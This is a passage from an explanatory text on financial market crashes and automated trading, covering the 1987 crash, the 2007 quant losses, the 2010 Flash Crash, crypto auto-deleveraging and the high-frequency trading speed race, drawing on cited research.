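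Leland later offered a reason why λ might be so high. In *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990), investors treat the price as a source of information. Some know something about what shares are worth, and a few know how many of the sales are mechanical. The rest see only a falling price. They reason that someone may have had bad news, so they lower their own estimate of the shares' value and hold off buying or even sell. If they had known that a formula was behind the sales, they would have seen the lower price as a bargain. With enough hidden selling of this kind, a tiny change in conditions can eliminate the higher equilibrium price, and the market jumps to a much lower one. In their model, this can happen even when relatively few investors use such strategies.

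The economist Sanford Grossman had argued before the crash that portfolio insurance does not show how many investors want protection. Put options do, through their price, because they trade openly. Without that information, people who might buy in a crash do not know how much money to set aside.

There is good evidence that portfolio insurance was not the main cause. Roll (1988) compared 23 national markets in *The International Crash of October 1987*. Nineteen fell by more than 20% that month, and the American fall was the fifth smallest in local currency. Portfolio insurance was largely an American practice, so it cannot directly explain larger falls in countries that hardly used it. Roll also observes that markets in Asia began to plunge before New York did on 19 October. This is a weaker argument, because New York had already fallen 10% the week before, and investors abroad had noticed.

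Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, doubted that portfolio insurance technology had changed much. Investors can tell without a computer that selling shares reduces risk, and funds that bought the insurance might have sold in a falling market anyway. In his survey just after the 1987 crash, 5.5% of institutional investors said they used portfolio insurance, while 10.2% said they had some kind of stop-loss policy. About half of the institutions and a third of the individuals said they had been thinking or talking about the 1929 crash in the days before the 1987 one. He thought these investors took the previous week's falls as a sign that the crash had come. However, the 5.5% figure counts institutions rather than money, and a few very large sellers did most of the insurers' trading.

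Shiller's account still has a loop in which falling prices cause people to sell, but part of *q* now comes from human fear. He quotes a study by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, which found that trading strategies using futures were not the "sole cause" of the fall but significantly accelerated and deepened it. That seems about right. S&P 500 futures fell from 312 before the crash to a low of about 185 on the Tuesday, then climbed to about 259 by the end of October. This partial recovery also fits a mix of causes, because prices should have recovered fully if the selling had been purely mechanical, and only slightly if it had been a purely rational response to bad news.

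### Losses without a crash: August 2007

The loop can also badly hurt a group of investors without most people noticing. In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that picked shares by computer model suffered sudden, heavy losses. David Viniar, then chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, said his firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, even one such move would be almost impossible in the lifetime of the universe, so the bell curve was plainly the wrong model.

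These funds buy some shares and sell others short, borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. A general rise or fall in the market then largely cancels out. The funds kept their holdings secret, so Khandani and Lo built a simple, similar strategy in *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* and calculated what it would have earned. Each day it bought the shares that had done worst the day before and sold short those that had done best. If a share's return the previous day was *r*ᵢ and the average over all *N* shares was *r̄*, its weight in the portfolio was −(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)/*N*. A share that had lagged the average by 2% got twice as large a holding as one that had lagged by 1%. The strategy normally profits because many such differences soon reverse.

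The simulated portfolio lost money on the Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, then made most of it back on the Friday. News about the companies could hardly explain this, because it would have had to hurt one list of shares and help another for three days, then reverse. Khandani and Lo proposed that at least one large fund, perhaps needing cash after losses elsewhere, had to close its positions quickly by selling the shares it owned and buying back those it had sold short. Other funds used similar models and held much the same positions, so they lost on both sides. Those trading with borrowed money then had to cut their own positions.

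Using records of individual trades, Khandani and Lo later dated two bursts of unwinding, one on 1 August from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. and another on 6 August from the opening until 1:00 p.m. They also simulated a simple market maker, which lost heavily in the week of 6 August but made money before and after. They infer that real market makers withdrew capital from 8 August. In the formula, this would mean that λ rose when the funds most needed to sell.

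The evidence for all of this is circumstantial. Khandani and Lo call their account of the unwinding a conjecture, and they did not identify the fund that sold first. The quick rebound is the best evidence for their account, because prices pushed down by forced selling recover once the selling stops.

### When prudent rules force sales

The rules that forced funds to sell in 2007 exist for a good reason, but they can require large sales after a small fall in prices. Suppose an investor puts in $10 million and borrows $90 million to buy shares worth $100 million. The lender requires a margin of 10%, so the investor's own money must be at least a tenth of the value of the shares. If prices fall by 2%, the shares are worth $98 million and the investor's own money shrinks to $8 million. That is enough for only $80 million of shares, so the investor has to sell $18 million worth. This is about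 9% of the holding for each 1% fall in prices, more than four times the rate at which portfolio insurance sold.

The investor must sell even more if the lender responds to the turmoil by raising the margin to 12.5%. The same $8 million then supports only $64 million of shares, so the investor must sell $34 million. Brunnermeier and Pedersen, two economists who modelled the link between borrowing and liquidity, call this a "margin spiral". Losses leave traders less able to buy, so the market becomes less liquid. Lenders respond by raising margins, which leaves traders with even less to spend, and both *q* and λ rise.

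Internal risk limits can also cause selling that leads to more selling. A bank may cap the loss it expects to exceed on only one day in a hundred. If prices start moving twice as much, the bank has to cut a position at the cap by about half. The limit permits larger positions in calm periods, so the bank can have more to sell when prices become volatile.

The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin call this kind of risk endogenous because it comes from how people in the market react to one another, not from outside events such as a bad harvest. They compare it to London's Millennium Bridge, which started to sway on the day it opened in 2000. As the bridge moved slightly, walkers adjusted their steps to keep their balance, and together their steps made it sway more. A bank's risk model can estimate how much prices moved in the past, but it usually leaves out the effect on prices when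 the bank and every other bank with a similar limit sell at once.

No single firm can fix this by dropping its limits. A lender that did not demand more margin in a crisis could go bankrupt when its customers did, even if all lenders together would be better off waiting.

### Crypto liquidations, 10–11 October 2025

In 1987 some insurers delayed their sales, which may have saved the market from a worse fall. Cryptocurrency exchanges leave much less room for delay, because their software closes losing positions automatically. Many of these closures happen in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. A trader can put up $1,000 and take a $10,000 position. A fall of roughly 10% then wipes out the whole stake, as *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains, so the exchange tries to sell the position before that point. If the sale loses more than the trader's stake,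 an insurance fund covers the difference.

On 10–11 October 2025, prices fell so fast that several large exchanges, including Binance and Hyperliquid, used their last resort, automatic deleveraging. The exchange forcibly closes or reduces profitable positions on the other side of the market, even though their owners are solvent. According to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026), most exchanges rank these traders by their percentage profit multiplied by their leverage (the size of the position relative to the trader's own money). A trader with a 50% profit and tenfold leverage scores 5 and loses the position before a trader with an 80% profit and twofold leverage, who scores 1.6. By one estimate, exchanges with this kind of queue handle 95% of trading in perpetual futures.

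Deleveraging can interrupt the loop. The exchange cancels a loser's position against a winner's instead of selling into an order book that has run out of buyers, so this does not directly move the price. But it may also start another round of selling. A trader who owns a coin may have sold futures on it as protection. In a crash those futures make a profit, and the exchange may close that position, which leaves the trader unprotected and with a good reason to sell the coin. Where traders pool their collateral across several coins, a loss on one can also force the sale of another.

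It is hard to establish how much of the fall came from these mechanisms. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) compares seven waves of crypto liquidations on Binance between May 2022 and October 2025, using minute-by-minute prices of bitcoin futures. It describes the October 2025 wave as a record, in which assets that traders had posted as collateral lost their intended value. This loss would have triggered liquidations even for traders whose bets had not moved against them. Binance no longer publishes records of individual liquidations, so the study had to infer forced selling within each day from the number of open contracts and the balance of buy and sell orders.

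*Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) points out that Hyperliquid publishes its rules and enough data for anyone to reconstruct its liquidations and deleveraging in detail, whereas outsiders cannot fully audit Binance's decisions. Researchers can therefore estimate *q* for the smaller part of the market that Hyperliquid handles, but for Binance they can only make an informed guess from the price.

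## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 and later sudden price breaks

Regulators had far better evidence about the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 than outsiders have about Binance, because they could see every trade in the market where the fall began and the account on each side. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by nearly 1,000 points that afternoon, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Most prices recovered within about half an hour.

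The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and trades only electronically. The press widely named the seller as Waddell & Reed, a fund company in Kansas. According to CME Group (2010), which runs the market, the sale hedged part of a $75 billion portfolio when bad news from Europe was already unsettling investors.

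### A target based on volume alone

The fund group used an execution program whose only target was to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. Such rules are common and usually sensible. They use volume as a proxy for liquidity, selling faster when trading is heavier because a busy market can normally absorb more.

On 6 May the proxy, trading volume, failed. High-frequency traders, firms whose algorithms trade within milliseconds or less and hold positions briefly, were among the first buyers. They soon wanted to sell the contracts, and often did so to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The program's formula counted trades between these firms the same way as purchases by a pension fund that planned to keep the contracts,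 and the program sold faster as volume rose.

As a simplified case, suppose other people trade *B* = 10,000 contracts a minute regardless of what the program does, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times in all. If the program sells 9% of the total volume *V*, then *V* = *B* + 0.09*mV*, which gives *V* = *B*/(1 − 0.09*m*).

| Times each contract changes hands | Total volume per minute | Program's sales per minute |
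|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,989 | 989 |
| 6 | 21,739 | 1,957 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9,000 |

Once *m* exceeds about 11, volume and sales keep growing until the order runs out. Unlike the loop behind portfolio insurance, this loop can run even if the price stays the same. If the sales also lower the price, both loops can run together.

CME Group recorded volume rising from 73,880 contracts in one five-minute period to 161,723 in the next and 247,653 in the one after that. Nine per cent of these volumes would be about 6,600, 14,600 and 22,300 contracts. On 6 May the fund group took about 20 minutes to sell 75,000 contracts. When it had last sold on this scale, it combined manual trading with programs that took account of price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

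In the terms used earlier, this was partly a problem of a badly specified goal. The fund group presumably didn't want to sell into a collapsing market, and each extra 1% fall cost it $19 million on the $1.9 billion of contracts it sold as prices fell. But others suffered most of the damage, including investors who had nothing to do with futures. A price limit would probably have protected both the fund group and everyone else, because their interests were aligned in this case.

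### Five seconds without trading

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The sell program starts |
| 2:41–2:44 | Fast traders sell about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier; prices fall sharply |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | Fast traders exchange over 27,000 contracts |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and prices stabilise |
| 2:47:54 | Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, trade at one cent |
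| About 2:51 | The sell program finishes |
| 3:08 | E-mini prices are nearly back to their level before the drop |

By 2:45:28, unfilled buy orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The program had been selling about 2,600 contracts a minute on average, enough to fill the remaining orders in less than half a minute. The exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds because a chain of stop-loss orders was about to push the price down by more than six index points, or roughly half a per cent. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the reopening price.

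The pause did not slow the selling program. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes afterwards, at more than twice the earlier pace, while the price rose. CME Group credits the pause with giving other traders time to provide liquidity, and the timing supports this. But one case can't show that the fall would have continued without the pause, since the price may already have been low enough to attract buyers.

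Many shares kept falling after futures prices had started to recover. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several of them under its own rules, but other exchanges did not, so orders went to those exchanges, where there were often fewer buyers. Some market makers had to keep a quote on display and used "stub quotes", such as a bid of one cent, which they never expected anyone to accept. When the real bids were gone, orders to sell at any price reached the stub quotes. As a result, Accenture, which had cost about $40 a share, traded at one cent almost two and a half minutes after the low in the futures market. At a joint meeting, CFTC and SEC staff described another share that seemed to stay at its stub price for ten seconds or more (CFTC and SEC, 2010).

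Many of the sellers were private investors whose stop-loss orders had been triggered. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels, and the exchanges cancelled them. In preliminary figures presented that month, the CFTC and SEC (2010) counted 326 affected securities. Almost 70% were exchange-traded funds, baskets of assets that trade like a share, and 27% of all such funds had trades cancelled.

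The 60% threshold for cancelling trades treated investors unevenly. An investor whose stop-loss order had sold a share at half its earlier price got nothing back. Someone who had bought shares at a 70% discount and quickly resold them at a profit could have the purchase cancelled and still owe the shares, which is a good reason not to buy in the next crash.

### What the fast traders did

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examines how each group of traders behaved, using the futures exchange's confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. The records included account numbers, and the paper classifies the accounts by their trading alone.

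Kirilenko and colleagues defined intermediaries as accounts that bought and sold all day without building up much of a position. To qualify, an account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash. Its end-of-day position could average no more than 5% of its daily volume, and its minute-to-minute holdings had to stay close to that final position, typically within 0.5% of daily volume. They called the 16 busiest intermediaries high-frequency traders and the rest market makers. Accounts whose net purchases or sales for a day were at least 15% of their volume were fundamental buyers or sellers, mostly institutions with a longer horizon. Most of the remaining volume came from "opportunistic" traders, many of whom probably exploited price gaps between futures and shares.

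| Group | Accounts on 6 May | Share of volume, 3–5 May | Share of volume, 6 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | 16 | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market makers | 179 | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Fundamental buyers | 1,263 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Fundamental sellers | 1,276 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Opportunistic traders | 5,808 | 30.8% | 40.1% |
| Small traders | 6,880 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

These shares complicate the regulators' account of the program's feedback. Total volume more than doubled on 6 May, but the fast traders' share fell. They supplied roughly a quarter of the extra volume over the whole day, and opportunistic traders supplied about half. Trades between fast traders made up much of the volume in the worst seconds but can't account for most of the day's increase. The program's formula would have responded the same way to the extra volume whoever was trading.

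The fast traders could absorb little of the selling. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and those of the market makers stayed below 1,500, while the program was selling 75,000. Both groups bought up to their usual limits as prices fell, and nobody in the E-mini market had a formal duty to keep buying. The fast traders then sold about 2,000 contracts just before the pause, as prices fell sharply again, while the market makers held theirs until after it.

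Kirilenko and colleagues then tested whether either group changed its behaviour. For every second, they compared the change in a group's holdings with the change in price, measured in ticks of a quarter of an index point. On ordinary days, the fast traders sold about 31 contracts in the same second for each tick that the price fell, while the market makers bought about 15. During the crash, the fast traders behaved almost the same way. The market makers almost stopped buying in the same second as a price fall, although they seem to have done part of that buying a few seconds later.

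Kirilenko and colleagues conclude from this that the fast traders did not significantly alter how they traded. But the fall lasted only about 800 seconds, so the fast traders' response to a tick could have changed by some 40% in either direction without the test detecting it. Even if their behaviour did not change, it could have been harmful under the new conditions. Selling 2,000 contracts quickly does little harm in a calm market, but at 2:44 p.m., when hardly any bids were left, it contributed to the fall.

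Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in a 2014 draft that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" by trading ahead of others. The published version makes more cautious claims about causes because prices and holdings affect each other.

### The case for the sell program

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official account did not persuade everyone in the industry. CME Group objected the day after the report's date, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and that the fund group sold more than half of them while prices were rising. The fund group accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, when prices fell most steeply.

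The 5% figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the program had little effect on prices. The program aimed at 9% of the previous minute's volume, so if volume doubled from one minute to the next, its share of current trading would be only 4.5% even as its sales sped up. A share of total volume is also a poor measure of pressure on prices when the same contracts are changing hands repeatedly. Sales by traders who wanted to sell and stay out matter more. Kirilenko and colleagues found that from 2:32 to the pause, fundamental sellers' net sales exceeded fundamental buyers' net purchases by 33,944 contracts. Without the program's sales of about 35,000 contracts in that period, the two groups would have nearly balanced, assuming everyone else had traded as they did.

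CME Group's point about the recovery is much stronger. If heavy selling by this program was enough to cause a collapse, prices shouldn't have risen while it sold even faster. The fall in price per unit sold, λ in the previous section, must have changed dramatically around the pause. The program's selling strained the market, and prices crashed because there were too few buyers to absorb it. This also fits Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula, which accounts for only a small part of the fall.

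Neither side in this dispute is quite neutral. CME Group had an interest in defending its exchange, and the order came from a user of that exchange. The regulators based part of their account on an early version of the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues, some of whom had worked for the CFTC, so the account and the paper do not independently confirm each other.

Accounts even differ on how the program placed its orders. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the program never sent an order that would trade at once against a waiting bid. If so, it only sold when buyers came to it and could hardly have pushed the price down directly. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen examined the fund group's trades and found that about half of its sell orders were market orders, which take whatever price is on offer. This supports the regulators, because it means the program did use up bids.

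### A broken link between two markets

Menkveld and Yueshen's paper, also called *The Flash Crash*, offers another explanation of why buyers were so scarce. The E-mini and SPY, a large exchange-traded fund, both follow the S&P 500. Arbitrageurs normally link the two markets, so a large sale of futures draws on buyers in both. They linked futures and shares in the same way in 1987, until order delays deterred them. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the link between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash and the recovery, leaving the sell program dependent on buyers in the futures market alone.

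The evidence from account records is mixed on this. Opportunistic traders took up most of the gap between fundamental sellers and buyers, and Kirilenko and colleagues think these traders were probably selling shares at the same time. SPY also fell by over 6% in the four and a half minutes before the pause, so arbitrageurs, or at least traders who watched both prices, must have passed much of the fall from one market to the other. The link between the markets may still have failed for some crucial seconds, when arbitrageurs could not trust the prices they saw, and Menkveld and Yueshen's argument requires only a brief failure. Their account is best seen as an addition to the regulators', because it explains why λ rose without disputing the role of the original selling.

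### Order-flow toxicity

Other researchers looked for signs of trouble before 2:32. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued in 2011 that market makers had faced "toxic" order flow for hours, meaning that they kept trading with people who knew more than they did. Market makers lose money on such trades and eventually withdraw from the market.

Their measure, called VPIN, divides trading into blocks of equal volume *V* instead of equal time. For each block it estimates how much of the volume came from eager buyers, *B*, and how much from eager sellers, *S*. It then averages the imbalance over the last *n* blocks:

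VPIN = (1/*n*) × Σ |*B* − *S*|/*V*.

If sellers initiate trades for 35,000 contracts in a block of 50,000 and buyers initiate trades for the other 15,000, the block has an imbalance of 0.4. VPIN is high when nearly all recent blocks are lopsided, which may mean that someone is trading on information others lack. Easley and his colleagues found abnormally high VPIN in the hours before the crash and proposed it as an early warning.

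Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in 2014. They found that VPIN peaked after the crash, too late to serve as a warning, and that it predicted volatility mainly because it was mechanically related to trading volume. Easley and his colleagues rejected the criticism. The weak point is the estimate of *B* and *S*. Easley and his colleagues inferred these from price changes, so the method itself tends to turn large price moves into large apparent imbalances. The market was certainly fragile before the program started, but fragile markets often don't crash, and regulators had already established the fragility more directly from high volatility and the falling number of offers.

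### The trader in Hounslow

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. American authorities accused him of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel before anyone could accept them. His software kept several very large sell orders a little above the current price and moved them whenever the price moved, so they were always visible but hardly ever traded. The orders looked like a mass of sellers, so other traders and their programs lowered their prices. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud.

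The regulators' 2010 report does not mention Navinder Sarao. His fake orders were a substantial part of the visible offers to sell on 6 May, and they may well have made the market more nervous. But he cancelled them at about 2:40, shortly before the steepest fall, and he had used similar methods on many other days without a crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin reconstructed the order book in 2017 and concluded that his spoofing was highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They thought the large sell order, executed disruptively in that day's market conditions, was enough to cause it. Sarao's guilty plea to spoofing was not an admission that he caused the crash. Unlike the fund group's program, his software worked by deceiving other agents, so a better optimisation target would not have made it harmless.

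### Treasury bonds, October 2014

On 15 October 2014 there was a similar break in the market for American government bonds, probably the most liquid in the world, but this time prices shot up. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. the yield on ten-year bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and then returned to about where it had been. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so this was a price rise of roughly 1.4%. A move of that size is unremarkable for a single share but huge for a Treasury bond within a few minutes, and there was no important news at the time, though weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier.

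A joint report by five American agencies in 2015 found no single cause and no equivalent of the fund group's order. Volume reached record levels while the number of offers near the current price shrank. High-speed trading firms did most of the trading and kept quoting close to the market price, but for smaller amounts. Banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices or briefly withdrew. Each response protects the firm that makes it, but if all of them happen within minutes, a fairly ordinary order can move the price a long way.

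So a sudden price break may not need a badly designed program. This inference is tentative, because investigators who find no trigger may have missed one, and the 2010 investigators did not identify Sarao.

### One wrong number, May 2022

The fall of 2 May 2022 began with a clear human error. A trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares, but he entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value, which created a basket worth $444 billion. A pop-up window listed 711 warnings but displayed only the first 18 lines, and he could dismiss it without reading the rest. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the basket. The other $189 billion went to a program that sold $1.4 billion of it in pieces before the trader cancelled the order, according to the account British regulators gave when they fined the bank in 2024.

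It was a public holiday in Britain, and trading was thin. Share prices fell in several countries, most sharply in the Nordic ones. Stockholm's main index fell by as much as 8% before closing about 2% lower.

The $1.4 billion sold by mistake in 2022 was less than the $1.9 billion of futures sold as prices fell in 2010. Both programs followed their instructions, and neither had a way to test whether those instructions were reasonable. A check for typing errors would have let the 2010 order through, because the owner intended to sell the full amount. Any check that compared the 2022 order with the size of the market would have stopped it. The 2022 program sold in small pieces, which gave the trader time to notice the mistake and kept more than 99% of the $189 billion from being sold.

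### Thousands of very small crashes

If ordinary programs can produce sudden price breaks, many may be too small and quick for people to notice. In 2013, Neil Johnson and colleagues reported finding 18,520 such breaks in American share prices from January 2006 to February 2011. They counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times in a row and fell by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, and counted upward spikes in the same way. Very short events were much more common than the frequency of longer ones would suggest. The researchers took this as evidence of a separate, all-machine world, too fast for humans to react to, where groups of algorithms compete and sometimes crowd into the same trade.

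Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon had already proposed a more ordinary explanation in 2012. American shares trade on many exchanges at once, and the rules generally forbid an exchange to trade at a price worse than the best one displayed elsewhere. A trader can avoid the delay of checking by sending an "intermarket sweep order", which tells an exchange to trade at once. The trader must then send orders to the best displayed prices on other exchanges at the same moment. But the rules protect only the best price on each exchange. Suppose the bids for a share are as follows.

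| Exchange A | Exchange B |
|---|---|
| 100 shares at $10.00 | 100 shares at $9.99 |
| 100 shares at $9.90 | 500 shares at $9.98 |
| 100 shares at $9.70 | |

A trader sends sweep orders for 300 shares to exchange A and 100 to exchange B. The order at A takes all three bids, and the price there instantly drops 3%, although B still has buyers for 500 shares at $9.98. Nobody has panicked, no other program has reacted, and the price will probably return once someone posts a new bid at A. Golub and colleagues studied the four most volatile months of 2006–2011 and attributed about two thirds of the very small crashes they found to such orders.

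This undermines the use of small-crash counts to measure how often algorithms cause crashes by reacting to one another. Automated agents are still involved, because programs send most of these orders. The programs send them to trade before prices change, without accounting for how a sudden drop affects anyone whose stop-loss order it triggers. The reply also covers only four unusually turbulent months, and its explanation does not account for about a third of the events in them. Price data alone cannot show whether those remaining events came from one large order or from several programs reacting to one another. Telling these apart would take account-level records, like those Kirilenko and colleagues had for the E-mini, from every exchange on which the share trades.

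## Competition on speed and the supply of liquidity

Crashes are rare, and on ordinary days automated trading affects investors mainly through the cost of buying and selling. Much of that cost is the spread, the gap between the best bid and the best ask. Spreads narrowed when automated trading replaced human traders. But automation also led firms to compete on speed, which adds to the cost of trading and brings investors almost no benefit.

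### From clerks to algorithms

In the early 2000s, the New York Stock Exchange still assigned each share to a specialist, a human market maker on the trading floor. The specialist's clerks typed the best bid and ask into the exchange's system all day and could barely keep up, so the prices on other people's screens could be out of date.

In 2003 the exchange replaced this typing with autoquote, software that displayed a new best price as soon as the order book changed. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, used the change to test whether algorithms make markets more liquid. Algorithmic trading and liquidity had both grown for years, but that did not show that one had caused the other. The exchange introduced autoquote in stages, starting with six large shares on 29 January, adding over 200 more in the following two months, and finishing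 with all the rest on 27 May. Until then, the researchers could compare shares that had autoquote with shares still waiting for it, so a general rise in the market could not distort the result.

The researchers' data did not show which orders came from algorithms, so they used the number of electronic messages relative to trading volume as a proxy. In the most active fifth of shares, message traffic rose by about 50% as autoquote arrived, which is hard to attribute to human traders. Among the largest fifth of companies, the distance from either the bid or the ask to the midpoint between them shrank by 0.50 basis points (hundredths of a per cent), compared with an average distance of 5.3 over 2001–2005. The cost investors actually paid, measured from the same midpoint, fell by 0.17 basis points, or 17 cents on a $10,000 trade.

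The best prices now applied to fewer shares, which could have cancelled the benefit for large investors. But the researchers estimated that an increase in algorithmic trading that narrowed quotes by 10% reduced the quantity on offer by only 4%. They found no reliable effect for small companies. Most of these got autoquote on the last date, which left few stocks to compare them with.

Revenue per trade for suppliers of liquidity rose after autoquote, although Hendershott and colleagues had expected algorithms to undercut the specialists and earn less per trade. If a market maker sells at $10.01 when the midpoint is $10.00, the investor pays one cent above the midpoint. If the midpoint is $10.004 five minutes later, the market maker has kept 0.6 cents of that and lost 0.4 cents because the price moved against the sale. After autoquote, the amount lost to price movements fell by more than the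 amount kept increased, so investors paid less overall. The researchers suspect that people had left their offers in the book after the market moved, and better-informed traders had traded against them, whereas an algorithm could cancel and replace an offer in time. The first algorithms may have faced little competition from one another and so kept part of the saving. Specialists took part in less of the trading in the largest shares.

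The abstract of the published version, quoted in *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* (2011) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, adds that algorithmic trading made quotes more informative. This is good evidence that replacing slow human quoting with software helped investors in large companies, but much weaker evidence about the effect of making fast software even faster. The 2008 version warned of an "unproductive arms race", in which market makers and the traders who exploit their outdated offers both keep buying better algorithms.

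### How the race works

Traders call an offer stale when news has changed the value of the asset but the offer is still at the old price. A race for a stale quote goes as follows:

1. Public news arrives, such as a jump in the price of S&P 500 futures in Chicago. A market maker's offer to sell a fund that follows the same index is now too cheap.
2. The market maker's program sends a message to cancel the offer.
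3. Other firms' programs have seen the same jump, and they send orders to buy at the old price. Traders call this sniping.
4. The exchange processes the messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If the cancellation is first, the snipers get nothing. Otherwise the fastest sniper gets the bargain and the market maker takes the loss.

All the firms in this race have the same information. Even if they see the news at the same instant and use the same equipment, one firm's message must arrive first, and that firm makes money.

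A made-up example shows how investors end up paying the snipers. Each day, 1,000 investors buy or sell 100 shares each, and the market maker charges them one cent a share, which brings in $1,000. A hundred times a day, news moves the share's value by 11 cents. Each time a sniper wins the race to trade 100 shares at the old price, the market maker loses 10 cents a share (11 cents less the one-cent charge), or $10. Five equally fast firms compete, one as market maker and four as snipers, and each wins a fifth of the races. The market maker loses 80 races and keeps $200 of its $1,000. Each sniper wins 20 races and earns $200. Since all five earn the same, none has a reason to change roles. Their incomes add up to the $1,000 the investors paid.

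Now someone offers a faster data link for $150 a day.

| One firm's daily profit | The other four keep the old link | The other four buy the new link |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the old link | $200 | $0 |
| It buys the new link | $850 | $50 |

Buying the link is better for the firm whatever the others do. Once all five have bought it, each wins a fifth of the races, as before. Investors still pay $1,000, but the firms now spend $750 of it on data links. They will face the same choice when the next, faster link becomes available.

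In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) developed the theory behind this example and looked for the race in price records from 2005 to 2011. They compared S&P 500 futures in Chicago with the exchange-traded fund SPY. The two prices move almost perfectly together over a minute or more, but in 2011 their correlation was only about 0.1 over ten milliseconds and close to zero over one millisecond. When one price briefly lags the other, a fast trader can buy in one market and sell in the other at a nearly certain profit.

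Competition normally erodes easy profits, but here it shortened the opportunities, from a median of 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, while the typical profit from each one hardly changed. The number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility and showed no lasting decline. Firms therefore had to be faster every year to compete for about the same profits. One company laid a new cable between Chicago and New York, at a reported cost of $300 million, to save about three milliseconds on the round trip.

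### Counting the losers

Budish and his colleagues estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year. They could not extend the figure to the whole market, because ordinary order-book data record only messages that change the book and so omit snipers' attempts that arrive too late.

Exchanges keep records of failed orders and cancellations. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022) used every message about the 350 largest British companies' shares on the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015. Two of the three researchers worked for the Financial Conduct Authority, which can demand such records. When one firm gets the shares and another receives a notice that its order or cancellation came too late, the researchers can identify the race and its loser.

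The researchers found an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute, for each company in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies. Most often, the winner was between 5 and 10 millionths of a second ahead of the first loser. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's but was processed first because of small random delays in the exchange's computers. An average race was worth only about £2, and a fifth of races showed a loss one second later. But races made up 22% of trading volume, and as much as 44% when the researchers counted messages up to three milliseconds apart as part of the same race.

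Six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the trading against waiting offers in races but had posted only 42% of those offers. On balance, therefore, money went from slower suppliers of liquidity to some of the six fastest firms.

The profits from racing came to 0.53 basis points of all trading outside races, or 53p on a £10,000 trade. Investors paid a little over 3 basis points in spreads, so Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%. Applying such rates to share markets worldwide, they estimate that racing profits total about $5 billion a year. A lobbyist for high-frequency traders had called widespread racing for stale quotes a "myth", but races account for a fifth of all trading. The charge of half a basis point is still too small to justify the journalist Michael Lewis's description of the market in 2014 as "rigged".

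The global figure is less reliable than the London ones because it assumes that nine weeks on one exchange are representative. It also measures the profit available to the racing firms rather than the resources wasted on speed. In the theory, firms enter the race until spending on speed uses up all the profit. But a few firms win most of the races, and they may well keep part of the $5 billion. That part would be a transfer from investors, not a loss to society. Another reason for caution is that Budish had proposed a remedy for the race years before he helped to measure its cost. Still, the method is transparent, and other evidence also suggests that the race raises trading costs. Andriy Shkilko and Konstantin Sokolov (2020) found that these costs fell when rain disrupted the microwave links between Chicago and New York and took away the fastest firms' advantage.

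This is consistent with the evidence from 2003. Aquilina and colleagues agree that electronic trading has, on the whole, made trading clearly cheaper, and that most of the fall in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. A market maker who cancels quotes within a second instead of a minute avoids many losses to people who read the news, but cancelling a few microseconds sooner only gives an advantage over other machines until they catch up.

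### Batch auctions

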